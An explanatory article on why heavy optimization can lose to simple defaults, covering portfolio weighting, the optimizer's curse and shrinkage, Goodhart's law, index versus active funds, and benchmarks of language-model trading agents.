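# When heavy optimization does worse than a simple default

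## What does it mean for optimization to lose to a default?

Optimization is the search for the option that scores highest on some measure, such as the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk, or the forecasting formula with the smallest error. In investing, forecasting, medicine and machine learning, researchers have found cases in which a simple rule does better than optimization, sometimes by a wide margin. This is surprising because the rule's own choice is usually among the options the search considers, so one would expect the search to do at least as well.

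Portfolio choice is a well-documented example. In 1952, Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money among assets for the best trade-off between expected return and risk. His method needs estimates of each asset's average return and of how the returns vary and move together, which investors usually take from past data. An equal split puts the same share into each asset and needs no estimates. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) compared the two methods in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, using monthly returns from 1982 to 2023 for ten US industry portfolios and the US market. Each month they computed the Markowitz weights from the previous ten years, held them for one month, and charged 0.5% on everything traded. They scored the results by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the riskless rate divided by the standard deviation of returns.

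The Markowitz portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.55 when it was fitted to the whole record and scored on that same record. On months that weren't used to set the weights, its ratio was 0.06, compared with 0.22 for the equal split.

The equal split is the *default policy* here, a simple rule that a person can follow without searching for the best option. The investor's *true objective* is a good return for the risk taken in the months ahead. Nobody can measure that in advance, so the search optimizes a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective. Here the proxy is the balance of return and risk over the past ten years.

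Optimization can improve a proxy and still leave the investor worse off. In *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* (2026), a portfolio of thirty Dow Jones shares built to minimize variance had lower yearly volatility on later data than an equal split (13.0% against 16.3%), but it also had a lower yearly return (10.1% against 17.2%) and a lower Sharpe ratio (0.77 against 1.05). The same problem arises with language models. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that having people carefully check whether an answer is helpful or accurate is expensive, so the company trains a second model to predict their preferences and uses its predictions as the proxy.

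*Optimization pressure* is how far a search moves the choice away from the default towards the highest proxy score. In one of the strategies in DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *1/N* (2006), a single setting roughly controls this pressure. The optimizer looks for the portfolio with the least variance, but no asset's share may fall below a floor. With N assets and a floor of 1/N, only the equal split is possible. If the floor is half that, the optimizer can move half the money around. With a floor of zero it can drop assets altogether, and with no floor it can short-sell some assets to buy more of others.

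For an AI model, we compare the probabilities of different answers instead of portfolio weights. The default is the *base policy*, the model's behaviour before the optimization in question, and the usual measure of distance from it is the *KL divergence*. This is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. If the base policy gives a short answer half the time and a long one half the time, and training shifts this to 10% short and 90% long, the KL divergence is about 0.37: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5). An unchanged model scores zero. A model that always gave the long answer would score 0.69, and one that always gave a reply the base policy produced once in a hundred times would score 4.6.

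### Disappointment is not the same as loss

People who say that an optimizer failed may mean that it fell short of its own forecast, that it gained nothing over the default, or that it did worse than the default. Only the last is a loss. Gelmini and Uberti's results contain all of these, for the same Markowitz method with the same ten-year window:

| Assets | Sharpe ratio when fitted and scored on the same data | Sharpe ratio on new months | Equal split | Result against the default |
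|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten S&P 500 sectors and the US market | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 | No clear difference (p = 0.18) |
| Ten US industries and the US market | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 | Loss (p = 0.02) |
| Twenty portfolios sorted by company size and book value, and four standard factor portfolios | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 | Win (p = 0.001) |

The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a gap this wide if the two strategies were equally good. The optimizer fell short of its predicted figure on every data set. In the bottom row it fell short by well over a third but still had twice the default's Sharpe ratio, so a shortfall alone is not a reason to give up optimizing. On the S&P sectors the default equal split looks better, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

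Even the win depends on what the investor wants. Gelmini and Uberti also computed the certainty equivalent, the riskless return that an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio. It was 0.34% a month for the same optimized portfolio and 0.80% for the equal split (p = 0.03). The optimized portfolio took very little risk and earned very little, so it suits hardly anyone except an investor who can borrow cheaply to scale it up.

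Theorists also distinguish useless optimization from harmful optimization. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when pushing the proxy further does not improve the true goal, and strong when it damages the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign case, in which the goal keeps improving even though the proxy has stopped distinguishing between the top options.

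These definitions compare more optimization with less, whereas losing to a default means scoring below the default on the true objective. Suppose the default scores 10 on the true objective, and the optimizer's score rises to 15 and then falls to 12 while the proxy keeps rising. The fall from 15 to 12 is *overoptimization*, and stopping earlier would have been better, but the optimizer loses to the default only if its score falls below 10.

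### What a fair comparison needs

The test data must be *out of sample*, meaning that they played no part in choosing the rule or the model. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that information from the test period can leak in through routine preparation, such as when an analyst smooths or rescales a whole series before splitting off the test period. Choosing the best of several models by their test scores also spoils the test, because the best score is then partly luck. *Can we create a ‘race to the top’ for weather forecasts* (2026) reports prominent cases of this in short climate records. The same paper points out that testing a globally trained AI weather model in a new country is not out of sample, because the training data already include that country's weather. Only data from the years after training, or forecasts made in real time, are fully out of sample.

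Returns have to be compared after trading costs. On the S&P sectors, the Markowitz portfolio traded 288% of its value in an average month. At a cost of 0.5% of the amount traded, that takes about 1.4% of the investor's money each month. The equal split traded 2.2%, which cost about 0.01%. More modern methods have the same weakness. Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023) found that machine-learning portfolios designed without regard to trading costs rely on short-lived patterns and earn poor returns after those costs. Their remedy is to include the costs in the optimization, so a fair test should also include optimizers that do this.

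The default should also be chosen before the comparison. Someone who tries fifty simple rules and reports the best one has found that rule by search. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, the study that Gelmini and Uberti repeated with newer data, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) used the equal split as a benchmark, not as investment advice. They chose it because it requires neither estimates nor optimization and because many investors already follow it.

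Researchers can exploit other settings in the same way. When Gelmini and Uberti shortened the estimation window on the S&P sectors from ten years to five, which also made the test start five years earlier, the optimizer moved ahead of the equal split, 0.18 to 0.14. Neither gap is statistically significant, but a researcher free to choose the window afterwards could have reported either method as the winner. Markowitz co-wrote a set of rules against this, Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz's *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (2018). Under these rules, according to Macrosynergy's *Modern backtesting with integrity*, researchers should settle the economic theory and the sample before they start and limit the number of attempts. The choice of data set can also tilt a result, so Li tests strategies on many data sets and judges them on the aggregate.

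### How a model can be right on average and still predict worse

*Overfitting* means fitting accidents of the data at hand, so that results are worse on new data. Statisticians explain it by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Bias is how far off the method's predictions would be on average across many samples of data. Variance is how much the predictions would change from one sample to another. Irreducible noise is the randomness in the outcome itself, which no method can remove.

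A crude rule can predict better than careful estimation, as in this example with invented but realistic numbers. Suppose that the true average monthly returns of a group of assets differ with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, while each asset's return varies around its own average with a standard deviation of 5 points. One investor estimates each average separately from 120 months of data. These estimates have no bias, but they have a variance of 25/120, or about 0.21. Another investor ignores the differences and uses the correct group average for every asset. That forecast has no variance and an average squared bias of 0.04. The irreducible noise is 25 for both investors. The second investor therefore has only about a fifth of the first's avoidable error, despite being wrong about almost every asset. Separate estimates would need 625 months of data, or about 52 years, to be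 as accurate as the group average.

Flexible models have this problem more severely. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit almost any pattern, which keeps its bias low, but some of the patterns in any sample are accidental, and a different sample would have produced a different fit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides error in AI training in a related way. Approximation error arises because the model cannot represent the best solution, estimation error because it learns from limited data, and optimization error because training ends before it finds the best fit. Developers often leave some optimization error deliberately by stopping training early.

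Bigger models do not always overfit more. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that today's neural networks often do best when they have far more parameters than the data seem to justify. In many systems, the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the fit to the training data improves. This pattern is called double descent, and classical theory did not predict it.

### Noise, overfitting and adaptation

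Three causes could explain why an optimizer loses to a simple default. *Noise* makes some options look better than they are, and a search for the top score tends to pick them (the "optimizer's curse"). *Overfitting* makes the rule itself depend on accidental patterns in the old data. *Adaptation* occurs when other people or systems change their behavior in response to the optimizer, so that a real relationship in the old data stops holding.

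All three belong to the literature on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

- **Regressional:** selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. The top scorer in an entrance exam is probably able, and probably also had a lucky day.
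- **Extremal:** the search reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low in winds beyond their design limits, so a link between measured speed and damage that holds in ordinary weather fails in a storm.
- **Causal:** the optimizer's own action breaks the link between proxy and goal. Enough windmills on a windy site slow the wind that made the site attractive.
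- **Adversarial:** other agents with their own aims exploit the proxy. In a perhaps legendary case, officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Noise corresponds to the regressional variant and is fairly harmless on its own. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, where every score has the same amount of random error, options with high scores are still better on average than the rest, though not as good as they look. Optimization loses to the default only when there is also something else, such as trading costs or errors that grow as the choice moves away from the default. Portfolios have both, and their errors grow because large bets for and against similar assets multiply any mistake in the estimates.

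Overfitting is harder to classify. It resembles the extremal variant when a model fails outside the range of its data, but Manheim and Garrabrant attribute many extremal failures in machine learning to *under*fitting, as when a straight line fits the observed range well but misses a curve beyond it. Overfitting to a small sample can just as well be a case of selecting for error.

The adversarial variant and much of the causal one involve adaptation. Maier and colleagues describe a form of it in machine learning, called performativity, in which a recommendation system changes its users' tastes and so changes the data it learns from. Some causal failures involve no adaptation, though, as when a teacher raises the measure by altering the grades.

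More data helps distinguish these causes because it reduces noise and overfitting but does little when people change their behaviour in response to the optimizer. Gelmini and Uberti added data for the industry portfolios by letting the estimation window grow from ten years to about forty instead of discarding old returns. Over the same test months, the Markowitz portfolio's Sharpe ratio rose from 0.06 to 0.39, well above the equal split's 0.22. This suggests that estimation error was the main cause of the original loss. The growing window did not help on the S&P sectors, where the record covers only 21 years.

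## Why does picking the best-looking option disappoint?

Suppose a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased (right on average), but each contains some random error. The chosen project will still, on average, be worth less than its estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

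A project can rank first because it is good or because it was greatly overestimated, and usually both play a part. Underestimated projects rarely rank first, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out among the winners.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. These may be different options.

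1. The winner's overestimate is its estimate minus its true value.
2. The best option's true value is at least as high as the winner's. Subtracting it instead therefore gives a result that is no larger.
3. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate. Replacing it with the best option's estimate again gives a result that is no larger.
4. What remains is the best option's estimate minus its own true value. This averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased. The winner's overestimate is never smaller than this, so it must average zero or more.

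In symbols, with V for estimates, μ for true values, w for the winner and b for the best:

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The truly best option is the same whatever the errors in the estimates turn out to be, so the error in its own estimate averages zero. But the errors affect which option looks best, so the value of that option is overestimated on average unless a truly best option always comes out on top. The proof works for any shape of error distribution.

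### How large is the gap?

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, every option is truly worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A single estimate has a 16% chance of exceeding 1, but the chance that at least one of ten does is 82%. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten. This average keeps rising as options are added, but more and more slowly, reaching about 2.04 with thirty options and 3.24 with a thousand.

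The gap between the winner's estimate and its true value is smaller when the options really differ. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 on average, and the winner is the best option 73% of the time. If they are worth −2, 0 and 2, the gap falls to 0.21 and the winner is the best option 92% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The original paper reported gaps of 0.22 and 0.05, which were far too small because of a simulation error.

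Shared errors also reduce the gap. Different plans for developing an oil field may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there, so an error in that estimate affects every plan. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is half a unit too high on average. If the errors are always the same, the winner's estimate is right on average.

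The bias can build up when a search runs in rounds. In *SAGE* (2026), a system of AI agents repeatedly rewrote a prompt and tested the new versions, for a total measured gain of 29.4%. The paper describes that figure as too optimistic because each round kept the version with the largest measured gain and counted that gain in full.

### When disappointment becomes a loss

Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that an option can disappoint and still have been the right choice. A commenter on the forum post *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* makes the same point with a thought experiment about an AI system that can rank any two options but can't estimate how good either one is. Its choices can't turn out worse than predicted, because it never predicts a value. Yet it would make the same choices as a system that does predict values, and people would get the same results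 from both.

An optimizer loses value only when it passes over a better option. Suppose ten options are each truly worth 0, their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and a default is known to be worth 0.5. An optimizer that picks the highest value, treating the estimates as exact, keeps the default only if all ten estimates are below 0.5. The probability of this is 0.691 for one estimate and 0.691¹⁰, or about 0.025, for all ten. The optimizer therefore leaves the default about 97.5% of the time, losing 0.5 each time. On average, its choice has an estimated value of about 1.54 and a true value of about 0.01.

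| Number of options, each truly worth 0 | Average estimate of the winner | Chance of leaving a default worth 0.5 | Average loss against the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 31% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 97% | 0.49 |
| 30 | 2.04 | over 99.9% | 0.50 |

Here, searching more options makes the result worse, even though the estimate for the chosen option keeps rising, so it would be best not to search at all.

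The *winner's curse* in auctions is a loss of this kind. *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) describes a sealed-bid auction for an item that is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows its value. Everyone bids according to their own guess, so the highest bidder is usually someone who guessed too high, and on average the winner pays more than the item is worth. The default of staying out of the auction has a known value of zero, so the average winner would have done better not to bid. Statisticians now also use the term for selected experiments and medical trials whose measured effects are too large.

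### Equal noise lowers the gain

Now suppose there is no default and the ten options really differ, with true values normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing at random gives 0 on average, and choosing with perfect information gives 1.54. If every estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate averages 2.18 and its true value averages 1.09. The winner is worth only half its estimate on average, but picking it is still much better than choosing at random, and better than taking a default worth 0.5.

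With errors three times as large, the winner's true value averages 0.49. More noise brings this average closer to that of a random choice but, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, never below it. Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, can remove even the gain over a random choice.

Whether always picking the best-looking option beats a known default depends on how much the options' true values differ. With ten options and errors of standard deviation 1, it beats a default worth 0.5 only if the true values have a standard deviation of more than about 0.62. In the earlier example, the options all had the same true value, so searching among them couldn't improve the result.

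Transport researchers have long disputed why roads and railways tend to cost more than planners predict. Bent Flyvbjerg, who has written much of the research on such overruns, argued that honest errors would scatter around zero, so the overruns must come from deliberate misrepresentation. Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that this doesn't follow. They took 461 road and rail projects proposed for Sweden's 2010–2021 investment plan, treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, and added random errors to create forecasts. Then they selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast benefit-cost ratios.

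Errors with a standard deviation of 30% led to average cost overruns of about 15% among the selected projects, and errors of 50% led to overruns of about 30%. Forecasts of benefits were too high by similar amounts. Stricter selection made the overruns larger, so a planner who responds to them by demanding a higher forecast ratio will see even larger ones. Even with large errors, the selected projects were much better value than randomly chosen ones.

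The simulation shows that selection could produce overruns of the size researchers observe, but not that it did. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed real Swedish projects through successive national plans. Estimated costs rose by 28% on average between the early and late planning stages, after adjustment for construction prices, but by only about 7% between the go-ahead decision and completion. A minority of projects with very large increases accounted for most of the rise. The optimizer's curse could explain some of this, since projects enter the plan based on early, uncertain estimates. But projects also change in scope during planning, and Eliasson mainly blames governments for hardly ever dropping a project once it is in the plan, however expensive it becomes.

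### Unequal noise favours the worst estimates

Picking the option with the highest estimate can do worse than picking at random when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose five options are worth 0.5 and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Five others are worth 0, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. One of the options worth 0 will have the highest estimate about 82% of the time, because their estimates vary more. Choosing the highest estimate therefore gives about 0.09 on average, compared with 0.25 for picking at random from all ten.

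The known default in the earlier example is an extreme case of this, since its value has no error, so it can never look better than it is. Someone who sets portfolio weights from past returns has a similar problem with the assets whose average returns are hardest to estimate.

Trials of COVID-19 treatments showed a similar pattern. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID-19 Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compared small and large trials of the same treatments. Small trials gave more extreme results in nearly three-quarters of the comparisons, and their odds ratios were about 15% more favourable to the treatment on average. Among small trials published before the first large one, the difference was 19%. Anyone who chose treatments by their best early results would therefore have tended to rely on the least reliable evidence. Noise can't explain the whole difference, because it would make small trials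 more extreme in both directions without making them more favourable on average. The small trials also had more problems with missing data and outcome measurement, and those with poor results may be less likely to be published.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates with some scepticism before comparing them. The decision-maker starts with a *prior*, a view of how the true values of such options are usually distributed, and combines it with each estimate. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the result is

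adjusted estimate = prior mean + b × (estimate − prior mean), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values and s is the standard deviation of the error. The adjustment is called *shrinkage* because it pulls each estimate towards the prior mean. An accurate estimate has b close to 1 and hardly moves, while a very noisy one has b close to 0 and moves most of the way to the mean.

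In the ten-option example, suppose the decision-maker expects such options to be worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then b = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. A typical winning estimate of 1.54 shrinks to 0.31, which is less than the default's 0.5, so the decision-maker keeps the default. An option now needs an estimate above 2.5 to replace the default. At least one of the ten has an estimate that high about 6% of the time, so the average loss falls from 0.49 to 0.03.

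With the right prior, shrinkage removes the disappointment. The adjusted estimate is the average true value of all options with that prior and that original estimate. Choosing the option with the highest adjusted estimate uses no information beyond the estimates, so it doesn't introduce a new bias.

Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking when all the options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates. It then matters only for predicting the result or comparing the winner with a default. Similarly, Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that adding a standard percentage to every cost estimate makes the overall budget more accurate but doesn't change which projects the planner selects. When the noise is unequal, shrinkage can change the ranking. In the example with five good and five poor estimates, it would nearly always lead to one of the better options. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the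 best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to avoid overestimating the winner or picking the wrong one.

van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (2025), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, applied shrinkage to medical trials. They estimated a prior from 18,368 trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of medical evidence. They measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome, a scale on which 0.2 counts as small. With their prior, a trial with a measured effect of 0.7 and a standard error of 0.7 has an adjusted effect of only 0.24.

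To check the method, they simulated a copy of the database in which they knew the true effects. Statistically significant results overstated the effect by 0.21 on average, the size of a small effect. After shrinkage, the average error was −0.01. But shrinkage slightly understated effects across all trials and did worse than the raw estimates for treatments with large true effects.

Inflated first results are common in real research too. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* (2016) examined 256 first studies with significant findings that later meta-analyses confirmed. Of these, 59% overstated the effect by more than half, and 38% more than doubled it. Since all of these findings held up, the problem isn't limited to false positives.

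### What if the prior is wrong?

Shrinkage needs a prior, and a wrong prior gives wrong adjustments. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argues that people often know too little about the underlying distributions to correct for the curse, so their attempts only move the bias from the estimates into the corrections.

The ten-option example shows how much the prior can matter. If the decision-maker thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, b rises to 0.5, and an estimate only has to exceed 1 to displace the default. The decision-maker then leaves the default 82% of the time and loses 0.41 on average, almost as much as without any correction.

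Smith and Winkler reply that part of the prior can be learned from the estimates themselves, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains. The variance of the estimates should be roughly the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. In the ten-option example, the estimates have a variance of about 1, which the errors alone would produce, so there is little sign that the options differ. But ten estimates are a small sample. Even if all the options had the same true value, the variance of the estimates would exceed 1 by chance about 44% of the time and suggest differences that don't exist.

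Companies that run many experiments have much more evidence to use. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares the results. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, randomly split the users in each of 1,026 such tests by one product team into two halves. Among the 168 tests with a p-value below 0.1 in one half, the effects were smaller in the other half, particularly in tests with fewer than twenty million users. They recommend using past tests to estimate the prior, but note that experimenters sometimes doubt whether old tests are a good guide to a new feature.

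Taking estimates at face value also implies a prior. It is the same as setting b to 1, which assumes that enormous true effects are as plausible as small ones. Few people believe that about a new drug or a redesigned web page. But correcting with an imperfect prior is sometimes worse than not correcting at all. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which a few experiments had very large true effects and the prior made no allowance for them. Ordinary shrinkage did worse than the raw estimates there because it reduced those large effects as if they were mostly luck.

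Their alternative widens the prior for experiments with large estimates, so that small estimates shrink a lot and very large ones hardly at all. They tested both methods on 167 experiments at Meta, each repeated on new users. Compared with using the raw estimates, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error in predicting the repeat results by 12%, and their alternative reduced it by 21%.

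## Why do most fund managers lose to an index?

An index fund holds the shares in a market index, usually in proportion to their market value, so its manager doesn't have to judge which ones are good. An active fund's manager tries to pick the better ones and charges more for it. In most parts of the stock market, most active funds earn less than the index they try to beat.

Since 2002, S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company behind the S&P 500 index of large US companies, has published counts of how many active funds trail an index. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active large-cap US funds trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025. Conditions were fairly easy for these funds in that half-year. The S&P 500 rose by 10%, while S&P's indices of medium-sized and small companies rose by 17% and 24%, so large-cap managers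 who also held some smaller companies had an advantage.

Active funds are more likely to trail an index over longer periods. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*, report that 80% of US stock funds trailed their benchmark over the year to December 2025, and 90% over the ten years to that date. One reason is that funds pay costs every year, while luck partly evens out over time. Suppose a fund trails the index by an average of 1 percentage point a year, with a yearly standard deviation of 5 points. It has a 58% chance of being behind after one year, 74% after ten and 86% after thirty.

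The research company Morningstar compares each active fund's return with the return on the average dollar invested in similar index funds, which also charge fees. Just over 40% of active funds beat that return in the year to June 2026. Over ten years, only 25% did, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026).

These counts include funds that no longer exist. Companies tend to close their weak funds or merge them into better ones, so a list of today's funds makes active management look too good. Suppose 100 funds start a decade, 50 close, and 25 of the survivors beat the index. Half of the survivors beat it, but someone choosing a fund at the start had a one in four chance of picking one that did. Morningstar counts a fund as a success only if it survived and beat its index rivals, and S&P uses a database that includes closed funds.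 Of the active funds that bought large, fast-growing US companies twenty years ago, 66% have closed and fewer than 1% beat their index rivals.

### Sharpe's arithmetic

William Sharpe, who devised the Sharpe ratio, argued in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) that active investors as a group must lose to index investors after costs. Let p be the share of the market that index investors own. The market's return before costs is then the weighted average of the two groups' returns:

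market return = p × index investors' return + (1 − p) × active investors' return

Index investors hold the market, so they earn the market return. Active investors as a group must then earn the market return too, whatever share of the market they hold.

Suppose shares worth $100 billion gain $10 billion in a year. Index investors own 40% of them and receive $4 billion. That leaves $6 billion for the active investors, who own $60 billion of shares, so both groups earn 10%. Some active investors may earn 15%, but only if others earn less than 10%. If costs are 0.05% a year for index investors and 0.75% for active investors, the index investors keep 9.95% and the active investors keep 9.25% on average.

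A gap of 0.7 points a year compounds over time. At a more typical market return of 7% a year, $10,000 would grow over thirty years to about $75,100 at the index investors' costs and about $61,600 at the active investors' costs.

The argument applies to the average dollar, so it doesn't prove that most funds must lose. Professional funds could all beat the index at the expense of private investors who trade badly. The argument also assumes that index investors never have to trade. In practice they buy when companies issue new shares or join the index, and Lasse Pedersen pointed out in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* (2018) that active investors can profit from those trades.

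### Are fees the whole explanation?

If fees were the only problem, one might expect about half of all funds to beat their benchmarks before fees. The institutional scorecard allows a check, because it covers both mutual funds and the accounts that managers run for large clients such as pension funds, with and without fees:

| Ten years to December 2025 | Trailed the benchmark before fees | Trailed it after fees |
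|---|---|---|
| Stock mutual funds | 71% | 87% |
| Institutional stock accounts | 72% | 80% |
| Bond mutual funds | 38% | 73% |
| Institutional bond accounts | 42% | 50% |

Fees are the main reason bond mutual funds lose to an index, since a majority of them beat it before fees. Even a small fee can put a bond fund behind because bond managers' returns lie close together. The gap between the upper and lower quartiles of returns was about a fifth as wide for institutional bond accounts as for stock accounts.

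Stock funds mostly trailed even before fees. Trading costs are part of the reason, because S&P adds a mutual fund's annual fee back to its return but not its trading costs. Another likely reason is that a few very successful companies often produce much of an index's gain. For example, an index of ten equally weighted shares returns 10% if nine of them return 5% and the tenth returns 55%. A manager who picks three of those shares at random has a 30% chance of holding the big winner and earning about 21.7%, and otherwise earns 5%. So 70% of such managers trail the index before costs, although their average return is 10%, as Sharpe's arithmetic requires.

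Managers report the institutional figures themselves, and not all of them report both versions. If managers with poor results are less likely to report, the true record is worse than the table shows.

### Why skill doesn't help more

Fund managers are usually well informed, but so are the people they trade with. If a share sells for $100 and a company report shows that it is worth $110, the first readers buy it and quickly push the price up, so later readers earn nothing from the same information. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, studied US share price moves after news headlines in 2026 and found no measurable gain left an hour after publication.

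This is a form of adaptation, and published trading signals weaken similarly. Once competition has removed most of the easy gains, much of the difference between managers' records is noise, so an investor who picks the manager with the best record is exposed to the optimizer's curse.

However, competition can't remove the gains completely. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so people would stop doing it and prices would no longer reflect all information.

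In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, some traders pay for information while others only watch the price. The price reflects part of what the informed traders know, but random changes in supply hide the rest. If being informed is worth more than it costs, more traders pay for information and the price reflects more of it, which shrinks their advantage until it just covers the cost. For instance, if research on a company costs $1 million a year and the first fund to do it can make $5 million, other funds will do the same research until each makes about $1 million from it, just enough to cover the cost.

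Sharpe's arithmetic still holds, because informed traders can earn back their costs from other active traders who know less. Indexing works partly because many other investors still do research that keeps prices roughly right, and index investors pay almost nothing for it. If everyone held the index, nobody would sell the shares of a failing company or buy those of a promising one, and a careful analyst could easily beat the index.

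### AI traders against the index

Language models can read far more news and company reports than a person can, so researchers have tested whether they make better traders. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave thirteen models $100,000 each in simulated money to trade twenty large US stocks from March to June 2025. Buying equal amounts of all twenty and holding them returned 0.4%. Chen and colleagues write that most models struggle to beat this portfolio, but in their results eight of the thirteen earned more, up to 2.5%.

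The test ignored trading costs, and the gaps in returns were small compared with the variation between runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, returned 1.9% on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. In a second comparison, every model trailed the passive portfolio from January to April 2025, when the market fell, and beat it from May to August, when the market rose.

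AI traders have done worse in longer tests. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, built a test called FINSABER and used it on FinMem and FinAgent, two trading agents whose creators had reported good results over six months on five or six shares. FinMem's creators had reported a 62% gain on Tesla over a period when the share itself lost 20%. When Li and colleagues repeated the Tesla test, FinMem gained 20% with one OpenAI model and 5% with another.

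They then tested both agents on data from 2004 to 2024, choosing shares from historical S&P 500 lists that included companies later delisted. With five randomly chosen shares in each period, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. When the shares were recent winners, FinAgent earned a higher yearly return than buying and holding (14.0% against 9.9%) but had a much lower Sharpe ratio (0.10 against 0.38).

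Wang ran six models through three periods of the US market, in 91 runs. When the models couldn't see company names or dates, their average returns in 2026 ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while an S&P 500 index fund returned 12.1%. In 2022 the fund lost 18.6% and all six models lost less, but mainly because they held so much cash. In the 2020 crash they sold near the bottom and bought back late. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its low and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

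To separate skill from such exposures, Wang calculated each run's *alpha*, the part of its return that general bets on the market, company size, growth and momentum don't explain. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. Replacing each share with a random one from the same industry worked about as well.

A simple trend-following rule beat the index fund in all three of Wang's periods. But the other four rules in the test all trailed the fund in 2026, so an investor would have had to pick the right rule in advance.

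Live tests avoid many of the problems of backtests, which are simulations on past data. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) gave models current prices and news for 50 days. 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes Alpha Arena, in which the US research lab Nof1 gives each model real money and lets it trade without human help. In the first season, in autumn 2025, six models traded cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 each for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%, while the other four lost between about 30% and 63%. Bitcoin ended the season roughly where it began, so holding it would have beaten four of the six. In the second season, the models traded US shares, and only an experimental version of xAI's Grok made an overall profit.

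Such short contests can't show much about skill. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model on the same market ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average when only the random seed differed. A live contest also can't be repeated when a new model comes out.

### When a backtest contains the future

JPMorgan obtained a much better result in July 2026 with eight AI agents that its researchers built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 中财网's *摩根大通AI代理回测跑赢60/40组合* (2026). The agents sorted market conditions into four types by growth and inflation, and moved money between shares and bonds accordingly. In a simulation of the past twenty years, the best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than a fixed portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, and its value fluctuated less. All eight beat the fixed portfolio after adjustment for risk.

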